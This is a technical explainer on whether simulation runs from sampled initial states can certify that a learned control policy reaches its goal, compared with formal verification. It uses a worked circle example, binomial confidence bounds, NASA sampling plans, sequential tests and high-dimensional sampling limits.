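# Can simulation from sampled initial states certify that a learned policy reaches its goal? A comparison with formal verification

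## The claim that a policy reaches its goal from every initial state

A controller takes a measurement of a physical system and returns a command, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. Engineers used to derive controllers from equations of motion. Increasingly they train them instead, usually as neural networks, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) or by having the network imitate a slower controller. Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights whether the system will reach its goal, so they check after training. They can simulate the system from many starting points and count the successes, or they can use formal verification, which computes a mathematical proof that covers every starting point in a set. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches sampling first and then formal methods. The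 results of the two methods are easy to confuse because "the controller reaches its goal" can mean several things.

### Policy, closed loop and run

A policy is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. The state is a list of numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds, that together with the actions determines what happens next. The policy and the system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the policy uses the new state to choose the next action. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, write the loop as x(t+1) = F(x(t), g(x(t))), where x(t) is the state at time t, F is the system and g is the policy. The equation has no random terms, so the initial state determines everything after it. A run is one simulated trajectory of the policy from one initial state.

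*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a wider definition that also allows a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind. A state then has a set of possible successors, so one initial state has many possible runs.

The claim concerns the closed loop of policy and environment, not the network alone. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise checks, which examine a single decision, from multi-step checks, which follow the trajectory. A policy can pass the step-wise check in every state, meaning that small input errors never produce a bad action, and still fail over a long run because those errors compound.

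The claim also needs an initial set, which contains the starting states it covers, a goal set, which contains the states that count as success when the system enters them, and a horizon, which is the time allowed. One example is the unicycle problem in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly comparison of verification tools. A simple car model starts with its first coordinate between 9.5 and 9.55, its second between −4.5 and −4.45, its heading between 2.1 and 2.11 and its speed between 1.5 and 1.51. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons issues a new command every 0.2 seconds. The car has to enter a small box around the origin within 10 seconds, nearly at rest and facing along the first axis.

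Simulation also needs a sampling law, the probability distribution from which the tester draws initial states. The system's equations do not supply this law, so the tester must choose one, commonly a uniform distribution over the initial set.

### A point on a circle

The following problem is small enough to solve exactly. A point moves around a circle, and its angle θ, measured from −π to π, changes at the rate dθ/dt = u. The formula u = −sin θ stands in for a learned policy. The goal set is |θ| ≤ 0.1, the horizon is 20, and the initial set is the whole circle, sampled uniformly. The policy pushes the point towards 0 by the shorter way round, strongly at the sides of the circle and very weakly near θ = π, opposite the goal.

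To solve it, put z = tan(θ/2). The chain rule gives dz/dt = (dθ/dt) / (2 cos²(θ/2)). Since dθ/dt = −sin θ = −2 sin(θ/2) cos(θ/2), the right-hand side reduces to −tan(θ/2), which is −z. So z decays exponentially:

tan(θ(t)/2) = tan(θ(0)/2) · exp(−t).

The point enters the goal set when tan(|θ|/2) has fallen to tan 0.05, or about 0.05. The arrival time for a start outside the goal set is therefore

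t = ln( tan(|θ(0)|/2) / tan 0.05 ).

A point that starts a quarter of the way round, at θ(0) = π/2, takes 3.0 time units to arrive, so half of all runs with uniformly drawn starts arrive within that time. Arrival times grow slowly as the start approaches π. At a small distance δ from π, tan(θ(0)/2) is about 2/δ, so each tenfold reduction in δ adds only ln 10, about 2.3, to the arrival time. A start 0.001 from π takes 10.6 time units. The arrival time exceeds 20 only when δ is below 2/(tan 0.05 · exp(20)), about 8.2e-8.

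The policy therefore fails to reach the goal within the horizon only from initial states within 8.2e-8 of π. This failure set makes up about 2.6e-8 of the circle, so a million runs from uniformly sampled initial states have a chance of 1 − (1 − 2.6e-8)^1,000,000, or about 2.6%, of including even one failure. The tester would also see little warning in the successful runs, because the slowest of a typical million reaches the goal at a time between 16 and 17, several time units before the horizon.

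### Two claims about the same policy

The universal claim is that the policy reaches the goal within the horizon from every state in the initial set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification methods it surveys as attempts to prove that, for all initial states in some set, the policy's trajectories satisfy a given specification. The probabilistic claim is that an initial state drawn from the sampling law fails with probability at most ε. On the circle, the universal claim is false, but the probabilistic claim is true for every ε above 2.6e-8.

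The universal claim implies the probabilistic one with ε = 0, under any sampling distribution on the initial set. The converse is false, and the probabilistic claim can switch between true and false when only the sampling distribution changes. For example, if the starts are drawn uniformly from the arc within 1e-7 of π, the failure probability is about 82%. Such concentrated starts are plausible because machines often start from a rest position. If the point parks at θ = π between jobs, every job fails, and the million uniformly sampled starts don't represent the conditions of use.

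The main reason to want the universal claim is that it needs no assumption about how initial states are distributed. But the claim can be too strict. One failure in 38 million starts may be acceptable if initial states in use really follow the uniform distribution and a failure does little harm, yet that one failure makes the universal claim false. Corso, Moss and colleagues list finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A tester can estimate the probability well and still not know whether a failure exists.

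### What a run can refute, and when runs add up to a proof

A single failing run refutes the universal claim, however many runs succeeded before it. Successful runs cannot prove the claim, because even a million of them test only a million points of a continuum. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification, the directed search for an initial state that violates the claim, also gives no guarantee when it finds no such state. For the probabilistic claim, no single run is decisive, but the count of successes gives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence.

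A failing run refutes the claim only if it is valid, and a simulated run may not be, because a simulator advances in finite steps and rounds its numbers. CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 comparison, starts by simulating random runs. Sasaki and colleagues report that when a run violates the specification, CORA checks it again by reachability analysis, which computes bounds guaranteed to contain the true trajectory. JuliaReach, another of the tools, picks an initial point and uses reachability analysis from the start.

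The circle example shows how rounding can make a simulation wrong. In double-precision arithmetic, the stored number closest to π is about 1.2e-16 too small. The policy's output there is also about 1.2e-16 in size, so when a simulator adds a fraction of it to the stored angle, the result rounds back to the same angle and the simulated point never moves. By the exact formula, a point starting at that angle reaches the goal at t = 40.3. The simulated failure to reach the goal therefore happens to be correct for a horizon of 20, but would be a false counterexample for a horizon of 50.

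If the initial set is finite and the loop is deterministic, the tester can prove the universal claim by running the policy once from every initial state and confirming that every run succeeds. With disturbances or randomness, a successful run shows only that the policy can succeed from that state, so the tester has to follow every possible branch. Model checking, the classical formal method for software, does this on a discrete model of the system. It explores all possible executions and either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it.

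In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer can store only about 2.2 billion different angles on the circle, few enough to test them all. If each run follows the exact formula, so that the simulator adds no error, every one of these starts reaches the goal. The stored angle nearest to π is 8.7e-8 away from it, just outside the failure set, and reaches the goal at t = 19.94. This proves the claim for the stored angles, but the claim is still false for the whole circle because the failure set lies between stored angles. Extending the result to the states in between requires a further argument that limits how differently neighbouring starts can behave.

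### By a deadline, eventually, and without entering unsafe states

Akinwande and colleagues define the reach property with a deadline. For every initial state, the system must be in the goal set at some step no later than the last step, T. That step can differ between initial states. The definition is stricter when disturbances are possible, because all the states that a given initial state could have led to must be in the goal set at the same step.

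Temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviour over time, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Signal temporal logic, its version for real-valued quantities, attaches a time interval to these operators. In this notation, the claim about the circle is "eventually, within [0, 20], |θ| ≤ 0.1". Without the interval, the claim sets no deadline, so a finite simulation usually can't refute it because the policy might still reach the goal after the simulation ends.

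A run that has not arrived by time 20 has missed a deadline of 20, whatever happens later. If the claim is only that the point arrives eventually, a run that has not arrived by time 20, or even 20,000, may still arrive afterwards. Computer scientists call such a claim a liveness property, and the newsletter Computer Things explains that only an infinite run can violate one. A run that starts 1e-12 from π has moved only about 0.0005 away from π by time 20 and looks stuck, but it arrives at time 31.3. A run that starts at exactly π never arrives. Telling the two apart requires a fact about the dynamics, here that sin π = 0, so the point at π does not move. A finite run can also show that the point never arrives if the loop is deterministic and the run returns exactly to an earlier state outside the goal without entering the goal in between, because the system must then repeat the same cycle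 forever.

Sadraddini and colleagues found that neural-network controllers can accidentally create such traps away from the goal. They divide the states outside the goal into those from which the system reaches the goal in finite time, those from which it breaks a constraint in finite time, and a remainder from which it does neither. The traps make up this remainder, and a system that starts there stays there. Their algorithm classifies an initial state by simulating forward until the run meets a region already known to be good or bad, so it never classifies a state in the remainder, however long it runs.

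Without a deadline, the policy on the circle fails only from π, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution. The probabilistic claim then holds with ε = 0, but the universal claim is still false. If π is also removed from the initial set, the policy eventually reaches the goal from every initial state, but no single deadline is long enough for all of them because the arrival time grows without limit as the initial state approaches π. If the initial set is instead restricted to |θ| ≤ 3, the policy reaches the goal from every initial state by time 5.7, so the universal claim with a horizon of 20 is true.

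In many applications, the route also matters. A reach-avoid specification requires the system to reach the goal without entering an unsafe set on the way, which temporal logic expresses as "not unsafe until goal". The avoid property of Akinwande and colleagues is slightly stronger, since it covers every step up to T, including those after arrival. Suppose the arc from θ = 1.5 to θ = 1.6 is unsafe. Every trajectory that starts between 1.6 and π has to cross it. These starts and the ones inside the arc make up about 26% of the circle. Almost all of them reach the goal on time, so a test that records only arrival would miss the violations.

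A policy that reaches its goal does not necessarily stay there. On the circle it does, because |θ| never increases. Sadraddini and colleagues address this through their choice of goal set. In their example, an inverted pendulum next to a wall, the goal is a region around the upright position in which a conventional linear controller provably keeps the pendulum balanced. The learned policy only has to bring the pendulum into that region.

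## What a number of successful runs says about the failure probability

A short calculation gives an upper bound on the failure probability from the number of successful runs. It assumes that the tester draws every initial state independently from the sampling distribution and fixes the number of runs before starting.

### The bound after N successes

Let p be the failure probability. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. Choose a small number β, such as 0.05, and find the p at which N straight successes have exactly probability β:

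(1 − p)^N = β, which gives p = 1 − β^(1/N).

If the true failure probability is above 1 − β^(1/N), the probability of N successes in a row is below β. So a tester who concludes after N successes that the failure probability is at most 1 − β^(1/N) is wrong with probability at most β, whatever the true value is, and the bound has confidence 1 − β. The bound is never above ln(1/β)/N and is very close to it for large N. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the bound for large N is about 3/N.

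A million successes therefore give a bound of 3.0e-6. On the circle the true value is 2.6e-8, so the bound is correct but more than a hundred times too high. Further runs lower the bound only until one of them fails. Lowering it to the true value would take about 115 million successes in a row, and the probability of that many runs without a failure is only 5%.

The table gives the number of runs needed to show that the failure probability is below a target.

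| Target | No failures, 90% confidence | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1e-6 | 2.30 million | 3.00 million | 4.61 million | 4.74 million |
| 1e-9 | 2.30 billion | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion | 4.74 billion |

Raising the confidence level by lowering β from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies the number of runs needed by only 6.9, whereas every tenfold reduction in the target failure probability multiplies it by ten. At 1,000 runs per second, a simulator needs 50 minutes of runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1e-6, and five weeks to show that it is below 1e-9. Physical robots are far slower. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual number of trials per setting as 10 to 60. Fifty trials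 without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

### When some runs fail

The same reasoning works when k of the N runs fail. The probability of seeing k or fewer failures is

F(k; N, p) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N − j),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The upper bound is the largest p for which this sum is still at least β. Statisticians call the calculation binomial tail inversion. It has no closed formula in general, but the sum falls steadily as p rises, so a computer finds the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. For k = 0 it reduces to the bound above.

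The upper bound on the failure probability can be well above the observed failure rate. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard give an example in which 5 of 2,000 runs fail. The observed rate is 0.25%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is 0.463%. As failures accumulate, the bound approaches the observed rate plus a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

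Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide an example of the bound at a large N. In *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a neural network to land a rocket in a simulator built by the launch company LandSpace. Each run starts about 2,000 metres up and as much as 550 metres off target along one horizontal axis, with the rocket falling at around 300 metres per second. The wind blows at up to 15 metres per second, and the policy can't observe it. A run succeeds if the rocket touches down within 5 metres of the target along each horizontal axis, nearly upright and moving at no more than 1 metre per second in any direction. Over a million initial conditions, the policy succeeded in 97.39% of runs, compared with 8% for the controller it replaced.

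That leaves about 26,100 failures, each of which refutes the universal claim for this simulator. If the initial conditions were independent draws, the failure probability is at most about 2.64% at 95% confidence, just above the observed 2.61%. Ten thousand runs with the same failure rate would have given an upper bound of about 2.9%. The main benefit of the other 990,000 runs is a large collection of failures to classify. In about 4,300 runs the rocket started to rise again before landing, and in about 300 it ran out of fuel. Most of the rest reached the ground but violated a landing constraint, most often the one on vertical speed. Jiang and colleagues observe that most failing trajectories end close to the edge of the goal set, while in a few the policy loses control of the rocket's attitude and the rocket lands far away. The failure probability doesn't distinguish a touchdown at 1.1 metres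 per second from a crash.

The number of runs is therefore a poor measure of how good a policy is. 459 successes in a row show with 99% confidence that a policy fails at most 1% of the time, by the zero-failure bound. This is a stronger result than the million rocket runs can support.

### How NASA chooses the number of runs

The rocket test reports a rate without a threshold for judging whether it is good enough. A requirement sets that threshold in advance. According to Hanson and Beard, a typical launch vehicle requirement at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center is that some condition must hold in at least a given percentage of cases, "with 10% consumer risk". Consumer risk is the probability of accepting a design that does not meet the requirement, so 10% consumer risk corresponds to 90% confidence. The engineers then choose a sampling plan, which sets the number of runs and the maximum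 number of failures allowed.

A requirement of 99.865% allows a failure probability of 0.135%. With β = 0.1, the binomial formula above gives a plan of 1,705 runs with no failures, 2,880 with at most one, or 3,941 with at most two. If the allowed failure probability is 0.27%, the zero-failure plan needs 852 runs. The 3,941-run plan permits only two failures, even though 0.135% of 3,941 is about five, because a policy that misses the requirement can still have few failures by chance.

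A small plan also rejects many good designs, which is the producer's risk. A design that fails 0.20% of the time meets the 0.27% requirement, but the 852-run plan rejects it about 82% of the time. Hanson and Beard calculate that a plan of 2,000 runs with two failures allowed rejects it about 75% of the time, and one of 20,000 runs with 44 allowed about 25%. A plan of 200,000 runs with 509 allowed almost never rejects it. A tester with a good policy and a fast simulator should therefore use a larger plan than the smallest one that could succeed.

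The plans also work for measured quantities such as peak acceleration or, in the circle example, arrival time. The longest arrival time in 1,705 runs is an upper bound, at 90% confidence, on the time within which 99.865% of all starts arrive, whatever the distribution of arrival times. In the circle example, the true value of that time is 9.15, well inside the horizon of 20.

Counting failures takes too many runs when a requirement allows only one failure in a million and the engineers can do only 2,000 runs. For such cases, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a probability distribution to the results, possibly only to the most extreme tenth, and reading the probability of the rare event off the fitted curve. On the circle this would work rather well. The share of starts that take longer than t is very nearly 12.7 · e^(−t) for large t, so an exponential curve fitted to the slowest 200 of 2,000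 runs would typically give the failure probability to within a factor of about three. But the method assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose the learned policy pushed the point back towards π whenever the point came within 1e-6 of π. The failure probability would be 3.2e-7, twelve times higher, and the 2,000 runs would almost certainly look the same. Hanson and Beard warn that the error from choosing the wrong distribution is hard to control.

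### Two layers of probability, and no dimension

A statement such as "the failure probability is at most 3e-6 with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 3e-6 bounds the chance that the next run fails when its initial state is drawn at random from the sampling distribution. The 95% accounts for the chance that an unlucky draw of a million starts missed the failures. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, describe these as two layers and note that critics find them hard to interpret. They regard this kind of guarantee as about the strongest available when the tester assumes almost nothing about the system.

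The 95% is the minimum share of repeated tests in which the procedure gives a correct bound. It is often misread as the probability that this policy's failure probability, p, is below 3e-6. But p is a fixed number, so the bound is either right or wrong. To assign a probability to p being small, the tester has to state before the test how plausible each value of p is. If all values are equally plausible beforehand, a million successes give a probability of about 95% that p is below 3e-6.

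The formula does not include the number of state variables. However complicated the system, each run counts only as a success or a failure, like a toss of a biased coin. Dietrich and colleagues used simulated runs to estimate the region in which a system can end up, then drew fresh runs and counted each one that ended outside the region as a failure. With ten fresh runs and β = 1e-9, they obtained a bound of 0.874 both for an oscillator with two state variables and for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with six. The formula 1 − β^(1/N) gives the same value. With 1,500 fresh runs, the bounds were 0.018 and 0.026, differing only because the number of failures differed.

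The bound limits the probability that a sampled initial state lies in the failure set. It does not show where that set is, and in a high-dimensional state space, a region with tiny probability can still be wide.

### What breaks the bound

The bound applies to the distribution of initial states that the tester sampled from. If no initial state is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times the bound. With c = 10, a bound of 3e-6 becomes 3e-5. On the circle, starts concentrated within 1e-7 of π make c about 31 million, which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it useless. Importance sampling deliberately samples from a different distribution, but it weights each run to correct for the difference.

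Ordinary changes in test conditions can greatly affect a policy's success rate. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy for cleaning up a spill with a robot arm. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the white towel and short blue mug from its training, and in 28% of 50 trials with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

**Dependent runs.** N in the formula is the number of independent draws, which may be much smaller than the number of runs. In a towel-folding test by Snyder and colleagues, each policy had 50 trials, with five initial conditions repeated ten times each. The repeats carry some information on hardware, because contact between robot and cloth varies, but would carry none in a deterministic simulator. Fifty successes from five independently drawn starts would then give a bound of 45% instead of 5.8%. Similarly, if 100 computers split a million runs equally and all start their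 random number generators from the same seed, the runs contain only 10,000 different starts, and the bound is 3e-4 instead of 3e-6.

**Choosing the best of several policies.** Training produces a series of saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, and it is natural to test them all and keep the best. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints, each of which truly fails 1% of the time, and that they fail on unrelated starts. Each has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will. The tester would keep a checkpoint that did so by chance, and the formula would put its failure probability at no more than 0.99%, which is below the true 1%.

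The correction for choosing among K policies is to replace β by β/K. Each of the K bounds is then wrong with probability at most β/K, so the probability that any of them is wrong is at most β, even if all the policies ran from the same initial states. In the example, the corrected bound is 2.5%, which holds. For a million successes and K = 100, the bound rises from 3.0e-6 to 7.6e-6. The same correction applies to one design with many requirements. Hanson and Beard mention hundreds of output values of interest for the Ares I rocket. Holding the total consumer risk for 100 requirements at 10% increases the zero-failure plan for 0.135% from 1,705 runs to 5,114.

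The tester must know K. This is difficult once developers have looked at the failures and retrained the policy on them, because the test set has shaped the policy in a way that nobody can count. The alternative is the holdout method that Dietrich and colleagues recommend, in which developers finish making choices before the tester draws a fresh sample and uses it once. Fresh samples are usually easy to generate in simulation.

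Extending a test until the result looks good raises the chance of a false pass. To show a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester could plan 299 runs with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each plan is valid on its own, but a tester who starts with the first and, after failing it, continues to the second and then the third gets three chances to pass. If the true failure probability is exactly 1%, the chance of having passed is 4.95% by the end of the first plan, 7.6% by the end of the second and 9.3% by the end of the third. With no limit on further extensions, the tester is certain to pass eventually.

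Snyder and colleagues measured this effect for comparisons between two policies. They simulated cases in which the new policy was no better than the old one and applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial. The false positive rate rose above the permitted 5%. They consider adding trials to an inconclusive test a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it produces a significant result.

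**Random dynamics.** If wind or sensor noise varies between runs, the failure probability is an average over both the initial states and the noise. A policy that always fails from 0.1% of the starts has the same average as one that fails 0.1% of the time from every start. The difference matters to an operator because retrying from the same start helps only with the second policy. Distinguishing the two policies requires at least two runs from each start. With the first policy, both runs always end the same way, whereas with the second, both fail only one time in a million. The rocket's 2.6% failure rate is such an average, because the wind differs between runs.

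NASA's engineers face the same problem with quantities that are unknown during design but fixed once a vehicle exists, such as its mass and the thrust of its engines. If each simulated run samples new values for them, the success rate over all vehicles can be 99.865% even though a heavy, slow vehicle would succeed much less often. Hanson and Beard therefore build separate "sluggish" and "sporty" vehicle models at the edges of the likely range. They simulate each one, randomly varying only the quantities that will still be unknown on launch day.

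### Tests that may stop early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when a few would be enough to settle the question. A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run and stop at any time. One such test keeps a score that starts at 1. To show that the failure probability is below ε, the tester chooses a number q smaller than ε, then multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) after each success and by q/ε after each failure. The tester can stop and accept the claim as soon as the score reaches 1/β. If the true failure probability is ε, the expected factor is 1, and if it is larger, the expected factor is below 1. So when the claim is false, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/β is at most β, by Ville's inequality.

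With q = 0, a single failure sets the score to zero for good, and reaching 1/β takes as many successes as the zero-failure bound requires. With ε = 1% and q = 0.1%, the score reaches 20 after 332 successes without a failure, compared with 299 runs for the fixed plan. A failure no longer ends the test, but the tester needs about 254 more successes to make up for it. With one failure, the test takes 587 runs, compared with 473 for the plan that allowed one failure from the outset. The extra runs are needed because the tester can check the results at any time.

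Snyder and colleagues designed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies when the tester can set a maximum number of trials. In the towel-folding experiment, one checkpoint succeeded 56% of the time and a later one 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum set, instead of 50. It does not save trials when the policies' success rates are close. Two general-purpose robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP reached no decision. The team estimates that reaching one would take about 500 trials if those were the true rates.

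They also compared two versions of Octo on three simulated tasks, with 500 trials per policy available for each task. STEP stopped after 36, 131 and 225 trials, or 392 in total instead of 1,500. They ran each test at an error probability of 1%, again dividing by K, so that they could claim one version was better on all three tasks with a total error probability of 3%. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential comparison to partial credit, so that a robot that completes 90% of a task gets more credit than one that never moves. Its test multiplies a score in the way described above. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

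Statistical model checking uses the same kind of sampling to check a system against a formal specification. The tool simulates random runs, checks whether each one satisfies the specification, and continues until it can bound the probability of a violation at the chosen confidence level. Unlike the model checking described earlier, it does not explore every execution.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds statistical verification into training. Its examples are a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor, with twelve, that has to fly to a commanded position and hover there. The verification tool samples initial states uniformly from an ellipsoid. A policy passes if, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios violate a limit on the state or earn less than a stated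 total reward. Reaching the goal counts only through its effect on the reward. When the tool finds violations, it adds those scenarios to the training set, the policy trains further and verification restarts from scratch. After a pass, the ellipsoid grows and the procedure repeats.

The final policies passed verification on regions with 6.14 times the volume of the initial one for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. The ellipsoid's axes grew by about 57% on average in both cases, but the quadrotor's volume grew more because its state has more dimensions. Four policies trained with versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all failed verification even though their training had converged. On the enlarged regions, they violated limits in 7% to 20% of the cart scenarios and 15% to 54% of the quadrotor scenarios.

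Restarting verification with new samples avoids reusing a test set, but the chance of wrongly passing a policy still grows with the number of attempts. If the loop tries 100 policies that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, and each has nearly a 1% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%. The stated 99% confidence holds for a single verification. To claim it for the whole loop, the tester has to divide the permitted error among the attempts or run one more verification on fresh samples after the loop ends.

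Curcio and colleagues also tested the first-stage policies, which had passed verification on the small initial region. On the cart, the version trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. They flew both first-stage quadrotor policies through a sequence of waypoints in a second, more detailed simulator, and neither completed the course.

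## Why samples leave gaps in a high-dimensional initial set

The bound on the failure probability does not depend on the number of state variables. But a failure set of a given probability can be much wider with twelve state variables than with two, and the failures inside it can be much worse. To rule out such failures, the tester must leave no large gap between starting points, and the number of starting points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

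### Grids, combinations and single coordinates

A grid is the obvious way to avoid large gaps between initial states, but its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per coordinate, a grid has 100 initial states in two dimensions, a million in six and 10^12 in twelve. A full quadrotor model has twelve state variables. At 1,000 runs per second, simulating from every grid point would take 17 minutes in six dimensions and 32 years in twelve. A million runs in twelve dimensions would allow only about three values per coordinate.

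Random starts cover the space less evenly than a grid does. If a tester divides a six-dimensional box into a million equal cells and draws a million starts uniformly at random, about 37% of the cells contain no start. Hitting every cell with 95% confidence takes about 17 million starts.

Suppose a policy with twelve state variables fails only when each variable starts in the top third of its range. This failure set is wide in every direction, but a uniformly sampled initial state falls in it with probability (1/3)^12, or 1.9e-6. A test of 100,000 runs misses it 83% of the time, and a test of a million runs misses it 15% of the time.

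The gaps between samples hide failures that require a combination of many variables, but adding variables doesn't make every failure harder to find. For example, if the policy fails whenever one particular speed is in the top 1% of its range, the failure probability is 1% however many other variables there are, and a few hundred runs will almost certainly reveal it.

### How bad a rare failure can be

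The miss distance h(x) measures how badly a policy fails from a start x. It is the distance between the run and the goal set at the run's closest approach. If the run enters the goal set, h(x) is negative and measures how deep inside the run gets. Suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the start by a distance s changes h by at most L·s. Suppose also that the starts are uniform on a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and that the failure probability is at most ε.

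Dietrich and colleagues prove that under these two conditions the worst miss can still be as large as L·ε^(1/n). The proof constructs an example. Take

h(x) = a − L·|x|,

a cone whose peak, of height a, is at the centre of the ball. Its Lipschitz constant is L. It is positive exactly where |x| is below a/L, and a ball of radius a/L fills a fraction (a/L)^n of the unit ball. The failure probability is therefore (a/L)^n, which equals ε when a = L·ε^(1/n).

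The table gives this worst miss for L = 1, in units of the radius of the initial set.

| Failure probability | 2 state variables | 6 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1e-6 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1e-9 | 0.00003 | 0.032 | 0.18 |

With two variables, a policy that fails from one in a million starts can miss the goal by only a thousandth of the radius, which may not matter. With twelve variables, it can miss by a third of the radius, and making failures a thousand times rarer reduces this only to 0.18 of the radius. The miss can be slightly larger if it peaks at the edge of the ball, because part of the peak's base then lies outside the initial set.

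Ignoring the factor for the confidence level, excluding every miss larger than γ takes N = (L/γ)^n successful runs, because N successes bound the failure probability by 1/N and so limit the worst remaining miss to L/N^(1/n). For L = 1 and γ = 0.1, N is 100 in two dimensions, a million in six and 10^12 in twelve. These numbers match those for a grid because both calculations count the balls of radius γ/L needed to fill the initial set.

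Choosing the starts cleverly does not help in the worst case. Suppose every run has only just reached the goal, so that h is 0 at every start tried. If there have been far fewer than (L/γ)^n runs, some ball of radius γ/L contains none of the starts, and a cone of height γ could be added to h inside that ball without changing any result. Because all the results are identical, they can't be used to decide where to look next. Dietrich and colleagues take this lower bound on the number of runs from the theory of zeroth-order optimisation, which studies how to find the maximum of a function from its values alone.

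The argument depends on the runs barely succeeding. A run that reaches depth m inside the goal set rules out any failure within m/L of its start, so a policy that succeeds with a wide margin needs far fewer runs. But the tester has to know L to calculate that distance.

### Recovering the shape of a reachable set

A tester can also use the runs to estimate the reachable set at some time T. If the whole set lies inside the goal set, every run has reached the goal by time T. The tester therefore needs to know how far the reachable set extends, and a bound on probability gives little information about that.

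On the circle, the sampled endpoints and the reachable set are about as far apart as they can be. After 20 time units, the reachable set is still the whole circle, because the motion stretches and squeezes the circle without breaking it. The starting states in the tiny failure set around π spread over everything outside the goal set, about 97% of the circle. But the endpoints from a typical sample of a million starting states all lie within a few thousandths of 0, which makes the reachable set look like a tiny arc.

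In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculate how many independent runs it takes to recover the set to within a distance r, meaning that every point of the true set lies within r of the estimate, and vice versa. They assume that the initial set has no thin spikes, that the sampling density never falls below a fixed fraction of the uniform density, and that the system's velocity, as a function of its state, has a Lipschitz constant λ.

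Under the last assumption, two runs that start a distance s apart are at most s·exp(λT) apart at time T. So every run that starts within r·exp(−λT) of a given initial state ends within r of that state's endpoint. The probability of drawing such a start is proportional to the volume of a ball of that radius, so it scales as the nth power of the radius. The tester needs enough runs to put at least one endpoint near every point of the reachable set.

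Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and let β be the permitted probability of error. Define

A = (R·exp(λT)/r)^n,

which contains the factor exp(nλT). With uniform sampling, the number of runs

N = 4^n · A · [ln(8^n · A) + ln(1/β)]

is enough to put an endpoint within r of every reachable point. How far the estimate extends beyond the true set depends on how the tester builds it from the endpoints. In the other direction, if N is below

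A · ln(1/(2β)) / 2^(n+1),

then for every method of estimation there is some system on which it fails with probability above β. The proof uses two ball-shaped initial sets, each with a small hole in a different place. The motion enlarges the holes until the two reachable sets are more than 2r apart, so no estimate can be within r of both. A tester can tell the two systems apart only if a run happens to start in one of the two places, and such starts are rare.

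With R = 1, r = 0.1, λT = 1 and β = 5%, a system with six state variables requires 7.3 million runs, and one with twelve requires 46 trillion. At 1,000 runs per second, the simulations would take two hours for six variables and about 1,450 years for twelve. Doubling the horizon multiplies the required number of runs by 403 in six dimensions and by 163,000 in twelve.

The numbers of samples that suffice are far larger, 5.8e13 and 1.8e26. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is correct for their dependence on r in a fixed dimension. But the constant factor between them grows roughly as 8^n, so the true requirement in twelve dimensions could lie anywhere in a range of more than twelve orders of magnitude.

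They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the states have four, six and eight variables. Every variable starts within about 0.1 of zero, and a weak controller tracks a slow reference motion for one second. They used the convex hull of the endpoints (the smallest convex set that contains them) as the estimate. They then plotted the error against the number of runs, N, on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. If the slope is −s, the error shrinks as N^(−s), so halving the error takes 2^(1/s) times as many runs.

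| State variables | Slope, uniform sampling | Runs to halve the error | Slope, adversarial sampling | Runs to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | 12 times as many | −0.35 | 7 times as many |
| 6 | −0.21 | 27 times as many | −0.27 | 13 times as many |
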